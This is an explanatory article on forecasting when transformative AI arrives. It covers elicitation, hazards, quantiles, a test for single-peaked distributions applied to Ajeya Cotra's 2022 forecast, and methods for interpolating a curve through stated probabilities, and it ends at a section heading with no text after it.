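# Turning a few stated probabilities into a full distribution for when transformative AI arrives

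## What a forecast of an arrival date contains

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers, companies and funders try to forecast when it will arrive, and these forecasts are known in the field as "AI timelines". A forecaster usually gives two or three numbers, such as a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. To use the forecast for other years, readers must convert these numbers into a full probability distribution, which spreads the probability over all the years. This conversion can add features that the forecaster never believed in, such as a period when arrival briefly becomes less likely.

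Statisticians worked on this problem long before AI forecasters did. They use the term "expert elicitation" for expressing what a person knows about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran for a British government project, in which five specialists produced a distribution for the number of long-term illnesses among people over 85 in 2035. The same methods apply to the arrival of transformative AI, although some are harder to use for an event that has never happened and may never happen.

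### Which event the date refers to

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, noted that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a much smaller change than he and his colleagues intended. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars.

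Defining the event by its size leaves its date ambiguous. Muehlhauser added in a footnote that AI might more or less lock in the transition well before most of the effects appear, just as developments up to 1810 may have guaranteed the industrial revolution's eventual impact. Two people who agree about the whole course of events can therefore name years decades apart if one is dating the invention and the other is dating the upheaval that follows.

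Forecasters therefore replace the phrase "transformative AI" with something easier to check. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast that she counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model forecasts a proxy for this, the date when someone could afford the computation to train a suitable system. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a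 panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

These are different events. Unlike the panel's AGI, which may cost five times as much as people, HLMI has to be cheaper than people and able to rewire a house. Tenfold growth depends more than the other two on businesses putting the machines to work, but Cotra thinks a system with gaps in its abilities could bring it about, so it might come before HLMI. Even a forecaster with a single view of the future therefore has a separate distribution for each event.

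Forecasts depend on which event counts as arrival. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. On the same day, they gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Wording can change the answer even where logic suggests it should not. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047 and for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, at 2116. Machines that can do every task, however, would seem able to fill every occupation.

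The definition also includes any conditions the forecast assumes. The HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast also has to account for the chance of a war or a pause.

### One forecast in several forms

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040. These are two points on her cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. The curve never falls as the date gets later. Reading it in the other direction, from a probability to a date, gives a quantile. Her 20% quantile is the end of 2030, and her 50% quantile, or median, is the end of 2040.

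The per-year probability is the chance that the event happens in a particular year, which is the slope of the cumulative curve. Her curve rises by 20 percentage points in the four years to 2030 and by 30 points in the ten years after that, so the per-year probability averages 5% up to 2030 and 3% over the following decade.

To tell whether she expects progress to slow down after 2030, one needs the hazard, which is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The idea comes from the study of waiting times. In *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, Rodríguez defines the hazard as the density of events at a given moment divided by the probability of reaching that moment without one. For whole years, Rodríguez gives the rule in *Discrete Time Models* that the probability of getting through several years without the event is the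 product of (1 − hazard) for each year.

If the hazard h is the same in each of the four years up to 2030, then (1 − h)⁴ = 0.80, and h is about 5.4%. Over the following decade, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 80% to 50%. If h is constant over that decade too, then 0.80 × (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.50, and h is about 4.6%.

| | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival in the period | 20% | 30% |
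| Average per-year probability | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of no arrival before the period | 100% | 80% |
| Yearly hazard, if constant within the period | about 5.4% | about 4.6% |

The per-year probability falls by two fifths, but the hazard falls by only about 15%. Most of the drop in the per-year probability comes from the one-in-five chance that the event has already happened before 2031, since it can happen only once. Had the hazard stayed at 5.4% throughout, she would have given about 54% by the end of 2040, close to her actual 50%. If 2030 ends without an arrival and she has learned nothing else, her probability for the next ten years should be 30 divided by 80, or 37.5%.

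Her two numbers fix only averages, however, so at least two different distributions fit everything she said. If the per-year probability is a flat 5% and then a flat 3%, the hazard rises to 5.9% in 2030, drops to 3.75% in 2031 and rises again to 5.7% by 2040. If the hazard is instead constant within each period, the per-year probability gradually falls.

A dip is a period whose per-year probability is lower than in the periods just before and just after it, so a fall alone is not a dip. If the forecaster adds a third number, 75% by the end of 2045, the five years after 2040 get 5% each. Her forecast then has a dip, because the 2030s get 3% per year and the periods on either side get 5%. She may have a reason for the dip, or she may simply have picked three round numbers.

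The last quantity is the chance of never, the probability that the event does not happen at all, or not within the period asked about. If the forecaster puts it at 20%, her cumulative curve levels off at 80%, so she has no 90% quantile. "Median" also becomes ambiguous. Rodríguez explains this with marriage, where the median can be the age by which half the population has married, or the age by which half of those who will ever marry have done so. The forecaster's median of the first kind is still the end of 2040. Her median of the second kind is the date when her curve reaches 40%, half of 80%, which falls in 2037 if her points are joined by straight lines.

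Published forecasts use both kinds. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's median year for it was 2050. An expert who held both views would give a 40% probability of agreement by 2050, which is half of 80%.

### Two ways of asking

Forecasters answer a fixed-year question with the probability of arrival by a given year, and a fixed-probability question with the year by which the probability of arrival reaches a given level. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of how statisticians collect such judgements, calls these the P-method and the V-method. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of each milestone within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and the other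 half for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

Each answer, in either format, is one point on a cumulative curve, but the format affects which curve respondents' answers imply. For HLMI, the 50% date from the fixed-year half of the survey was twice as far away as the date from the other half. Someone with a complete curve in mind would give points on the same curve in either format.

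The formats also miss different parts of the distribution. A respondent who expects HLMI within five years can only answer the fixed-year questions with three high probabilities, which don't show when in the first decade she expects it. Fixed-probability questions adjust to each person's range, but they require her to know what a 10% or 90% chance feels like. Mikkola and colleagues also point out that people have trouble judging tiny probabilities, which makes the tails hard to estimate.

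### Coherence and calibration

A forecaster's numbers are coherent if they all fit one distribution that she accepts. Someone who gives 50% by 2040 and 45% by 2045 has made an arithmetic mistake, because the probability of arrival by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Numbers that follow the rules of probability can still imply a distribution that she rejects. For example, the yearly probability of arrival might dip in the 2030s. A forecaster who expects a long shortage of chips might accept that dip. If she rejects it, either her numbers need changing or the curve fitted to them is wrong. Mikkola and colleagues describe a practical remedy, in which the analyst fits a curve, shows it to the expert and lets her revise her answers.

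Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% should happen. O'Hagan reports studies in which people gave ranges that they were supposedly 95% sure contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did. He acknowledges that the researchers may have favoured quantities with surprising values, which would explain some of the misses. A range that is too narrow in this way can still be coherent.

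So a forecaster can pass either test and fail the other, and smoothing an awkward curve does not make it more accurate. Calibration is also much harder to check here. Transformative AI will arrive once at most, and an arrival in 2034 would neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 20% by 2030. The evidence has to come from the forecaster's answers to many other questions, and it is uncertain how far skill at those carries over to a date that may be decades away.

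### Four choices between a belief and a published curve

Turning beliefs into a published curve requires choosing the question, the points to ask for, and the curve to fit through them. With several forecasters, it also requires choosing a method of pooling, which means combining their distributions into one. The survey by Grace and colleagues is a useful example because they describe each step. They asked about HLMI, on the condition that science continues undisrupted, and had each person give three points in one of the two formats.

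They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The gamma is a parametric family, meaning a set of curves given by one formula with a few adjustable numbers. It has only two such numbers, so the fitted curve generally cannot match all three of the respondent's answers exactly. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a chance that transformative AI never arrives.

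Even when a distribution matches the stated probabilities exactly, others can match them too, so the forecaster still has to choose. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows three cumulative curves that pass exactly through the same median and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) but have widely differing tails. Experts often cannot state probabilities more finely than to the nearest 5%, so even more curves are consistent with their answers.

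Grace and colleagues pooled the individual curves by taking their mean. The main alternative is to bring the experts together to agree on one set of judgements, though a senior or forceful member may dominate the group. O'Hagan, who favours discussion, observes that a distribution from a pooling formula is not the belief of any individual. For example, if half of a group is confident of arrival before 2035 and the other half is confident of arrival after 2070, their average has two humps with a long trough between them, unlike any member's own forecast. Cotra described a similar split to Filan, in which some people talked as if human-level AI might come any day and others as if it were some 70 years off. She thought that each person's distribution should be wider, with a single hump.

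How much these choices matter depends on which part of the curve a plan uses, and that is often not the median. Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to fund work aimed at particular institutions and kinds of AI system. If she had found no plausible story for arrival within 30 years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would have become more appealing. In the example above, a project that will produce results only at the end of 2031 has about a 23% chance of coming too late, a figure the forecaster never stated. Someone planning for 2060 needs the half of the forecaster's distribution that lies beyond 2040, and her two numbers don't specify how that half is spread over the later years.

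## A published forecast with a dip, and how to test for one

In August 2022 Cotra updated the forecast she had made with her computation model two years earlier. She now gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved ten years closer, and Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the post on another forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader there asked him to add the word "median" to the title, so that nobody would think Cotra considered the years before 2040 safe.

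Cotra included 2036 to check an earlier claim rather than to trace the shape of a curve. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%.

Elsewhere in the post, Cotra gave a fifth number while explaining that her distribution had become narrower. She wrote that her probability used to rise from 10% to 60% between about 2032 and about 2064, and now did so between about 2026 and about 2050. This implies a 10% chance by about 2026, and adding that point to the other four gives the forecast a dip. The table counts years from 2022.

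| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Average per-year probability | Chance of no arrival before the period | Yearly hazard, if constant within the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 100% | about 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.25% | 90% | about 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 85% | about 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.75% | 65% | about 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1% | 50% | about 2.2% |

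The per-year probability halves in the late 2020s and then rises to more than two and a half times that lower level. The dip appears whether "by 2026" means the beginning or the end of that year. The first period lasts between 3.4 and 4.4 years from the date of the post, so its average is between 2.3% and 2.9% per year, still far above 1.25%.

Cotra did this arithmetic for only two of the periods, getting an average of over 3% per year for 2030 to 2036 and almost 4% for 2036 to 2040. She added that the yearly figure would rise within the earlier of these periods. The numbers readers later questioned were for periods she had not worked out.

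### What readers objected to

One reader plotted the five numbers, assuming for simplicity a constant per-year probability within each period, and said the dip between 2026 and 2030 seemed unjustified. The reader suggested 5% by 2026 instead of 10%. Another reader proposed keeping the 10% but moving it to the middle of 2027 or to 2028, because Cotra seemed to have thought less about the 2026 figure than about those for 2030 and 2036. Either change makes the per-year probability rise steadily until 2040.

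| | As stated | 5% by 2026 | 10% by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-year probability from 2022 to the first date | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.7% |
| Per-year probability from the first date to 2030 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly hazard from 2022 to the first date | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Yearly hazard from the first date to 2030 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Chance of arrival by 2030, if none by 2026 | 5.6% | 10.5% | about 9% |

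The last row shows why this matters in practice. Someone who held to the original numbers and saw 2026 pass without transformative AI would give it only a 5.6% chance of arriving by 2030. Halving the 2026 figure nearly doubles that chance. The reader who proposed 5% similarly said that shifts of a few years could change what people do when timelines are very short. The last row's figure for the 2028 repair assumes a constant per-year probability up to 2028.

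Smaller changes would also have removed the dip. It disappears once the 2026 figure is 7.5% or less, or once the date for 10% is later than about April 2027.

Not everyone wanted the numbers changed. One commenter asked whether growth in computation might reach a limit before 2026, which could justify a bump before then. Another agreed that the repaired version was more coherent but worried about losing track of the original intuition of a 10% chance by 2026. In a further comment, someone said the number was a bit too high regardless of coherence and leaned towards 2027 or 2028, but admitted that such intuitions change from day to day.

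Readers also questioned the other end of the forecast, where the per-year probability drops from 3.75% to 1% at 2040. One thought the hazard after that date should be much higher. Cotra's numbers imply that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

Cotra replied that some of her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more, but that she wasn't sure the pattern was a bad sign. She argued that spending on computation was growing quickly because it had started from a low level, and that at some point in the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing it. With inputs growing more slowly, the probability would also rise more slowly each year. The counterargument was that spending growth would slow at some point, but that her numbers made sense only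 if one was quite sure it would slow right around 2040. Uncertainty about the date should make the drop more gradual.

We can estimate how much difference this makes from her own hazards, 6.3% until spending slows and 2.2% afterwards. The probability of arrival by 2050 is the 60% she stated if the slowdown comes in 2040, about 68% if it comes in 2045, and about 74% if it comes in 2050. A forecaster who finds these three dates equally likely should say about 67%. Cotra's reply put the slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s, later than her numbers imply, so the reader had the better argument on this point.

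The date of the slowdown remains uncertain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the start of the slowdown in computation growth much earlier, around 2029. The slowdown may also matter less than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on her model, found it close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than the model's 30%. If much of the progress comes from better algorithms, it might not stall when spending does, although researchers need computation to test new algorithms.

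### What the stated points fix

Both complaints are about the years between the stated points. The points limit the probabilities for those years, because a cumulative curve never falls. If Cotra gives 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, her probability for any date in between must lie between 15% and 35%. On a graph, the curve must stay inside a box whose lower left corner is one stated point and whose upper right corner is the next. Her forecast is a chain of such boxes joined at the corners. The last box begins at 60% in 2050 and has no right-hand edge.

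In risk analysis this is called a probability box. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) defines it as a pair of cumulative curves that bound the unknown curve from above and below as tightly as the available information allows. Each new quantile brings the two bounds closer, and they coincide when the whole curve is known.

The boxes can't be made any smaller without further information. *Probability bound analysis* (2020) proves this by contradiction for someone who knows only the minimum, median and maximum of a quantity. In that case, the lower bound stays at 0 until the median, jumps to 50%, and stays there until the maximum. For Cotra's forecast, the curve could stay at 15% until just before 2036 and then jump to 35%, or make the same jump at the start of 2030, without breaking any rule of probability.

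Nobody believes in leaps like that, and a modest assumption about the curve's shape shrinks the boxes a great deal. From the points alone, the probability of arrival by 2033 could be anything from 15% to 35%. But Cotra also says that the yearly probability is lower early in this period and higher later. The cumulative curve must therefore bend upwards and lie below the straight line between the two points, so the probability of arrival by 2033 is at most 25%.

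Suppose also that the per-year probability keeps rising until 2040. Then no year before 2036 can exceed 3.75%, the average for the four years after 2036, so the three years from 2033 to 2036 add at most 11.25 percentage points. The figure for 2033 is therefore at least 23.75%. Her points and the two statements about shape narrow the range from 20 percentage points to little more than one.

### A test for a single peak

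The shape that most forecasters have in mind is a single peak, where the per-year probability rises to a maximum and then falls. Zobel and Munk (2026), in *Quantile characterization of univariate unimodality*, give a formal definition. Write f(t) for the per-year probability at time t. The distribution has a single peak if, for any three times x < z < y,

f(z) ≥ the smaller of f(x) and f(y).

So the curve never falls and then rises again, though it can have flat stretches. The cumulative curve therefore bends upwards until the peak and downwards after it.

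You can test a forecast for a dip by calculating the average probability per year between each pair of consecutive stated points. If the average for one period is lower than the averages for the periods just before and after it, no single-peaked distribution passes through all the points.

The three periods, in order of time, are A, B and C, and their averages are a, b and c, where b is smaller than both a and c. Some time x in A has f(x) ≥ a, because f cannot be below its own average throughout A. Likewise, some time y in C has f(y) ≥ c. Every time z in B lies between x and y, so if the distribution had a single peak, f(z) would be at least as large as the smaller of a and c. The average b would then be at least that large too. But b is smaller than both a and c, so the distribution cannot have a single peak.

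The proof doesn't depend on the curve's formula or smoothness, and the periods don't have to be adjacent. Zobel and Munk's wider definition also allows a lump of probability exactly on the peak date. The result still holds, because the straight lines joining the stated points must get steeper before the peak and flatter after it.

Conversely, if the averages rise and then fall, joining the points of the cumulative curve with straight lines gives a single-peaked distribution, provided the probability left after the last point is spread thinly enough. A forecaster can therefore check whether the stated probabilities allow a single peak by doing a few divisions, before drawing a curve.

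Cotra's yearly averages are 2.5%, 1.25%, 3.3%, 3.75% and 1%. They fall, rise and fall again, so the forecast fails the test, and the complaint about the late 2020s holds for any curve that fits her figures. Without the 2026 figure, the averages are 1.9%, 3.3%, 3.75% and 1%, and the forecast passes. Her list alone had no dip, and the sentence about the width of her distribution introduced it. The drop after 2040 passes in either case because a single-peaked curve can fall at any rate after its peak. The complaint about the 2040s was a disagreement about the future of AI spending.

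Smoothing therefore cannot remove this kind of dip without changing a stated probability. A gamma curve has at most one peak, so any gamma curve fitted to Cotra's five points must miss at least one of them. The fitted curve will look reasonable, and someone who sees only the graph won't know that a probability was changed. It is better to choose the change openly, as the two readers did.

The reader who suggested 5% by 2026 also mentioned raising the probabilities for 2026 to 2030, but raising only the 2030 figure doesn't work. If Cotra keeps her other numbers, including 10% by 2026 and 35% by 2036, the decade between those dates has 25 percentage points, or 2.5% per year, the same as the average for 2022 to 2026. A 2030 figure below 20% therefore leaves a dip before 2030, and a higher one creates a dip afterwards. At exactly 20%, avoiding a dip requires a constant 2.5% per year from 2022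 to 2036, which contradicts her remark that the per-year probability would rise during the early 2030s.

Smaller changes remove the dip if two numbers change at once. With 8% by 2026 and 17% by 2030, the first three averages become 2%, 2.25% and 3%. Cotra put "about" in front of all her numbers, and moving two of them by two points each is enough to remove the dip, so it is weak evidence that she believed in one.

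Forecasters who answer fixed-probability questions can apply the same test to the time each percentage point takes. Zobel and Munk prove that a distribution has a single peak exactly when the time needed for each further bit of probability first shrinks and then grows. Cotra's forecast takes 0.4 years per percentage point up to 10%, then 0.8, 0.3, 0.27 and 1. The time grows to 0.8 before it shrinks to 0.3, so the forecast fails this version of the test too.

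They also require that the date not jump as the probability increases, a condition earlier work had missed. A jump means a stretch of time with no probability. In their example, half the probability is spread evenly from 0 to ½ and the other half evenly from 1½ to 2. Someone who gives only 10%, 50% and 90% dates could hold a view like that without it showing in their answers.

### A dip in the hazard is a different thing

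A forecast can have a dip in its per-year probability but not in its hazard, or the reverse. Because the chance that the event has not happened yet can only shrink, the hazard must rise whenever the per-year probability rises from one period to the next. When the per-year probability falls, the hazard may rise or fall.

Here are two invented forecasts made at the end of 2026. The first gives 30% by the end of 2036, 55% by 2046 and 70% by 2051. The second gives 30% by 2031, 50% by 2041 and 68% by 2051.

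| | First period | Second period | Third period | Dip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast, per-year probability | 3% | 2.5% | 3% | yes |
| First forecast, hazard | 3.5% | 4.3% | 7.8% | no |
| Second forecast, per-year probability | 6% | 2% | 1.8% | no |
| Second forecast, hazard | 6.9% | 3.3% | 4.4% | yes |

Someone who made the first forecast could believe that AI research gets steadily closer to success, with no slow decade. The per-year probability dips only because the forecast assigns a good part of the probability to arrival by 2036. The second forecast looks smooth on a graph of per-year probabilities. But it implies, in a way the forecaster may not have noticed, that if transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in a given year falls in the 2030s and rises again in the 2040s.

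The proof in the previous part also works with the hazard in place of f. If the middle of three periods has a lower hazard than the periods on either side, no curve through the points can have a hazard that rises to one peak and then falls. The right test depends on the claim. A planner who wants to know which years are most likely to contain the event needs the per-year probability. Arguments about trends in research, such as Cotra's about spending, concern the hazard.

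Cotra's forecast dips in the late 2020s on both tests, so the dip can't be explained by there being less probability left. The hazard also falls by almost two thirds at 2040. Readers were already thinking about this fall in terms of the hazard, without using the word. The reader who plotted the numbers pointed out that they imply a 23% chance of arrival in the four years after 2036 if it hasn't happened by then, and thought this rather high. The complaint about the 2040s was that the chance of arrival over those ten years, given none by 2040, was too low at 20%.

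### Where dips come from

A dip can come from the stated numbers, from the method of drawing the curve, or from a real belief that the event will happen either early or late. The single-peak test distinguishes the drawing method from the other two causes. If the stated numbers pass the test but the published curve still has a dip, the drawing method introduced it.

Epoch AI, a research group, published a review of forecasts in 2023 that contains a small example. The review lists Cotra's forecast as 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050, 90% by 2077 and 97% by 2100. Cotra gave no figures beyond 2050. The group filled such gaps with values from a gamma curve fitted to the known figures, and warned that the result would probably miss some important parts of what forecasters believed.

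The listed probability rises by 30 percentage points between 2050 and 2077, or about 1.1 points per year. That is slightly faster than the previous decade's 1 point per year, so the row has a second, very shallow dip in the 2040s. This dip comes from mixing stated and fitted values. The faster rise after 2050 conflicts with a footnote in which Cotra said her probability would climb "very slowly" to 75% if most of the models behind her short timelines were wrong.

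If the numbers themselves fail the test, the forecaster may or may not believe in the dip. Cotra's earlier forecast suggests an explanation for hers. In 2020 she gave 10% by about 2032, 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 60% by about 2064. Counting from 2020, the averages are 0.8%, 1.25%, 2.5% and 0.7% per year, which pass the test. Two years later she made the dates for 10% and 15% six years earlier. The gap between them stayed at four years, but the time left before the 10% date shrank from twelve years to four, which tripled the average yearly probability over that period.

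The same thing can happen to anyone who updates by sliding dates towards the present. The early part of the old curve gets squeezed against today's date, so a forecast that rose smoothly now has a bump at the start. This probably happened to Cotra, since she gave no reason in her argument for the late 2020s to be slow. She expected spending to keep growing through those years and to level off much later.

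A forecaster can defend a dip if they expect one of two scenarios. Either current methods succeed within a few years, while investment is still growing fast, or they turn out to lack something that takes decades to find. Transformative AI is then less likely to arrive in the years between than in those on either side. The commenter who wondered whether growth in computation would hit a limit before 2026 made this kind of argument to Cotra, and some forecasters deliberately give their distributions this shape.

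Still, believing in two scenarios is not enough to produce a dip. If each scenario has a bell-shaped spread of dates, and the two are equally likely and equally wide, their average has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, if each has a standard deviation of eight years, scenarios centred on 2032 and 2045 would merge into a single hump, because the centres are 13 years apart and two peaks would require more than 16. To get a dip, the forecaster has to be fairly precise about when each scenario would play out. Cotra's reader made the same demand about the end of the spending boom.

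To test whether a dip reflects what the forecaster believes, ask them about the claim it implies. For example, an interviewer could have asked Cotra whether, if 2026 passed without transformative AI, she would give it less than a 6% chance of arriving in the following four years. If the forecaster says yes and can give a reason, the curve should keep the dip, but if the figure surprises them, they should change one of their stated probabilities.

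Asking a forecaster for a whole curve avoids having to build one from a few numbers, but she still has to supply the parts she has thought about least. In a later dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Cotra gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and a graph of her full distribution. The dialogue's introduction describes the graphs as very rough, especially in the tails.

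## Drawing a curve through the stated points

With the 2026 figure that a reader proposed, Cotra's forecast has five numbers: 5% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Getting a probability for 2033 or 2045 requires drawing a curve through them, starting from 0% in 2022. The numbers allow the probability per year to have a single peak, so any dip in it must come from the method of drawing the curve.

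### Straight lines

The simplest method joins the points of the cumulative curve with straight lines. If the probability of arrival is 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, it is 25% by 2033, the midpoint. This makes the distribution piecewise uniform, meaning that arrival is equally likely in every year between two neighboring points.

There is a principled argument for this. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, looks for the distribution that matches an expert's quantiles and otherwise adds as little information as possible. He measures the added information as

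∫ f(t) ln( f(t) / g(t) ) dt

where f is the per-year probability and g is a background distribution that the analyst chooses in advance. If the background is uniform, so that all years start out equal, minimising this quantity is the same as maximising entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

The stated points fix the probability p of each period, so we can treat each period separately. In a period of w years, f must average p/w. The function x ln x is strictly convex, so the average of f ln f is smallest only when f equals p/w throughout the period. A flat per-year probability within each period is therefore the unique answer.

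The argument assumes that the forecaster believes nothing beyond the stated points, which is rarely true. Cotra wrote that the yearly probability would rise between 2030 and 2036, and a flat 3.3% leaves this out. Cooke instead needed a neutral way to score how informative each panel member was, which requires the same background for everyone.

Straight lines also make the per-year probability change abruptly at every stated date. In Cotra's forecast, it drops from 3.75% to 1% in 2040 only because 2040 is her median.

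The answer changes with the background. Cooke's main alternative is log-uniform, which gives equal probability to equal ratios of time, so arrival 5 to 10 years away is as likely as arrival 10 to 20 years away. He recommends it for people who reason in orders of magnitude. Between stated points, the per-year probability is then proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of years from the date of the forecast. Cotra's probability of arrival by 2033 rises slightly, to 26.4%, but the per-year probability now falls from 4.5% to 2.6% between 2030 and 2036, jumps to 4.3%, and falls again. The dip just before 2036 comes entirely from the background. The result also depends on the date from which t is counted. If t is counted from the year zero, the ratio of 2050 to 2030 is close to 1, and the log-uniform background is practically uniform over those years.

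A background also needs a start and an end date. Cooke extends the range of the answers by a fixed percentage on each side, which works well when experts state their 5% and 95% quantiles. With Cotra's points, a 10% extension would end the range in 2052 and put her remaining 40% probability into less than two and a half years.

### Cubic splines

A cubic spline removes the jumps. It uses a separate cubic polynomial for each period and joins the pieces so that the slope and curvature match at every stated point. The usual "natural" version also sets the curvature to zero at both ends. Using a spline assumes that the per-year probability changes gradually, with no sudden turns.

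This procedure can produce a cumulative curve that falls. Through Cotra's points, the natural spline reaches 60.02% about a year before 2050 and then drops back to 60%, so the per-year probability is slightly negative for the last year. The error is tiny here, but it depends on the stated probabilities. If she had given 55% by 2050 instead of 60%, the spline would have risen to about 57% in the mid-2040s and then fallen, making the per-year probability negative for more than four years. This kind of overshoot is most likely where a steep stretch of the curve meets a shallow one.

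Fritsch and Carlson worked out exactly when a cubic stays monotone, meaning that it never turns back, in *Monotone piecewise cubic interpolation* (1980). Their method has two steps:

1. Choose a provisional slope at each stated point by averaging the straight-line slopes on either side, giving more weight to the shorter period.
2. Reduce any slope that is too steep for the curve to stay monotone. It is enough to cap each slope at three times the smaller of its two neighbours.

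At 2040, the neighbouring slopes are 3.75% a year over four years and 1% a year over ten. Their weighted average is (10 × 3.75 + 4 × 1) / 14, or 2.96% a year. This is below the cap of 3%, so the slope stays at 2.96%.

Most people who use a monotone cubic today use a later variant called PCHIP, which is available in the Python library SciPy. *Piecewise Monotone Interpolation*, from the documentation of the Python package splines, gives the formulas for both the earlier method and PCHIP. PCHIP takes a weighted harmonic mean of the two neighbouring slopes, which lies nearer to the smaller one. At 2040 this is 42 / (24/3.75 + 18/1) = 1.72% per year. Two methods called "monotone cubic" therefore give per-year probabilities at Cotra's median that differ by a factor of 1.7.

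Fritsch and Carlson promised a curve without extraneous "bumps" or "wiggles", but this applies to the cumulative curve, and its slope, the per-year probability, can still ripple. Suppose a forecaster says at the end of 2026 that there is a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, 25% by 2036, 50% by 2041 and 60% by 2046. The average probabilities over the four intervals are 1%, 4%, 5% and 2% per year, so they pass the single-peak test. But PCHIP gives a per-year probability that rises to 4.8% in 2035, falls to 4.4% at the end of 2036 and climbs to 5.8% two years later. Anyone who plots only the cumulative curve will miss this dip. With Cotra's points the ripples are about 0.02 percentage points and can be ignored.

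The end of the curve causes more trouble because the last point has no later period to average with. Both variants instead extend the trend of the last two periods. For Cotra's forecast this gives a negative slope, which the rule replaces with zero. Her per-year probability then falls to zero in 2050, with 40% of the probability still unassigned. If any of that 40% belongs to later years, the per-year probability has to rise again after 2050, so the method has created a dip there. An analyst can avoid this by asking for a later point or by setting the final slope by hand.

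For this reason, some software treats the ends of the distribution separately. The *distfromq* package from reichlab, which rebuilds distributions from forecast quantiles, uses a method such as a monotone cubic between the stated points and a formula-based curve beyond them.

### Interpolating on another scale

Another option is to transform the numbers, draw the lines on the new scale and transform back. A common choice is to plot log-odds against log-time. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, −2.9 at 5% and +2.9 at 95%. The log-odds scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, so a move from 1% to 2% is a much bigger step than one from 50% to 51%. Any line on the log-odds scale converts back to probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%.

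Cotra's probabilities of 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036 convert to log-odds of −1.73 and −0.62. Those dates are 8 and 14 years after 2022, and 2033, at 11 years, is 57% of the way between them in log-time. Linear interpolation therefore gives log-odds of −1.10 for 2033, or 25.0%. This assumes that, within each period, equal proportional increases in waiting time shift the odds by equal factors. The lines still have corners, so the per-year probability still jumps. It also dips slightly, from 3.4% in 2033 to 3.2% just before 2036, then jumps to 4%.

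A forecaster who thinks in terms of hazards may prefer to interpolate the accumulated hazard, −ln(1 − p). Straight lines on this scale mean a constant hazard within each period, so the per-year probability falls over the period. For Cotra's points, it falls from 3.8% to 2.9% between 2030 and 2036 and then jumps to 4.3%, with a smaller dip just before 2030.

The hazard itself rises in steps until 2040 and then drops, so it has no dip in this case. Straight lines preserve a single peak in whatever quantity is the slope on the chosen scale, but they can add a second peak in the others. For instance, with straight lines on the ordinary scale, Cotra's hazard falls to 2% in 2040 and then rises to 2.5% by 2050. So the analyst should choose the scale to suit the claim the forecaster is most sure about.

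### Four curves through the same five points

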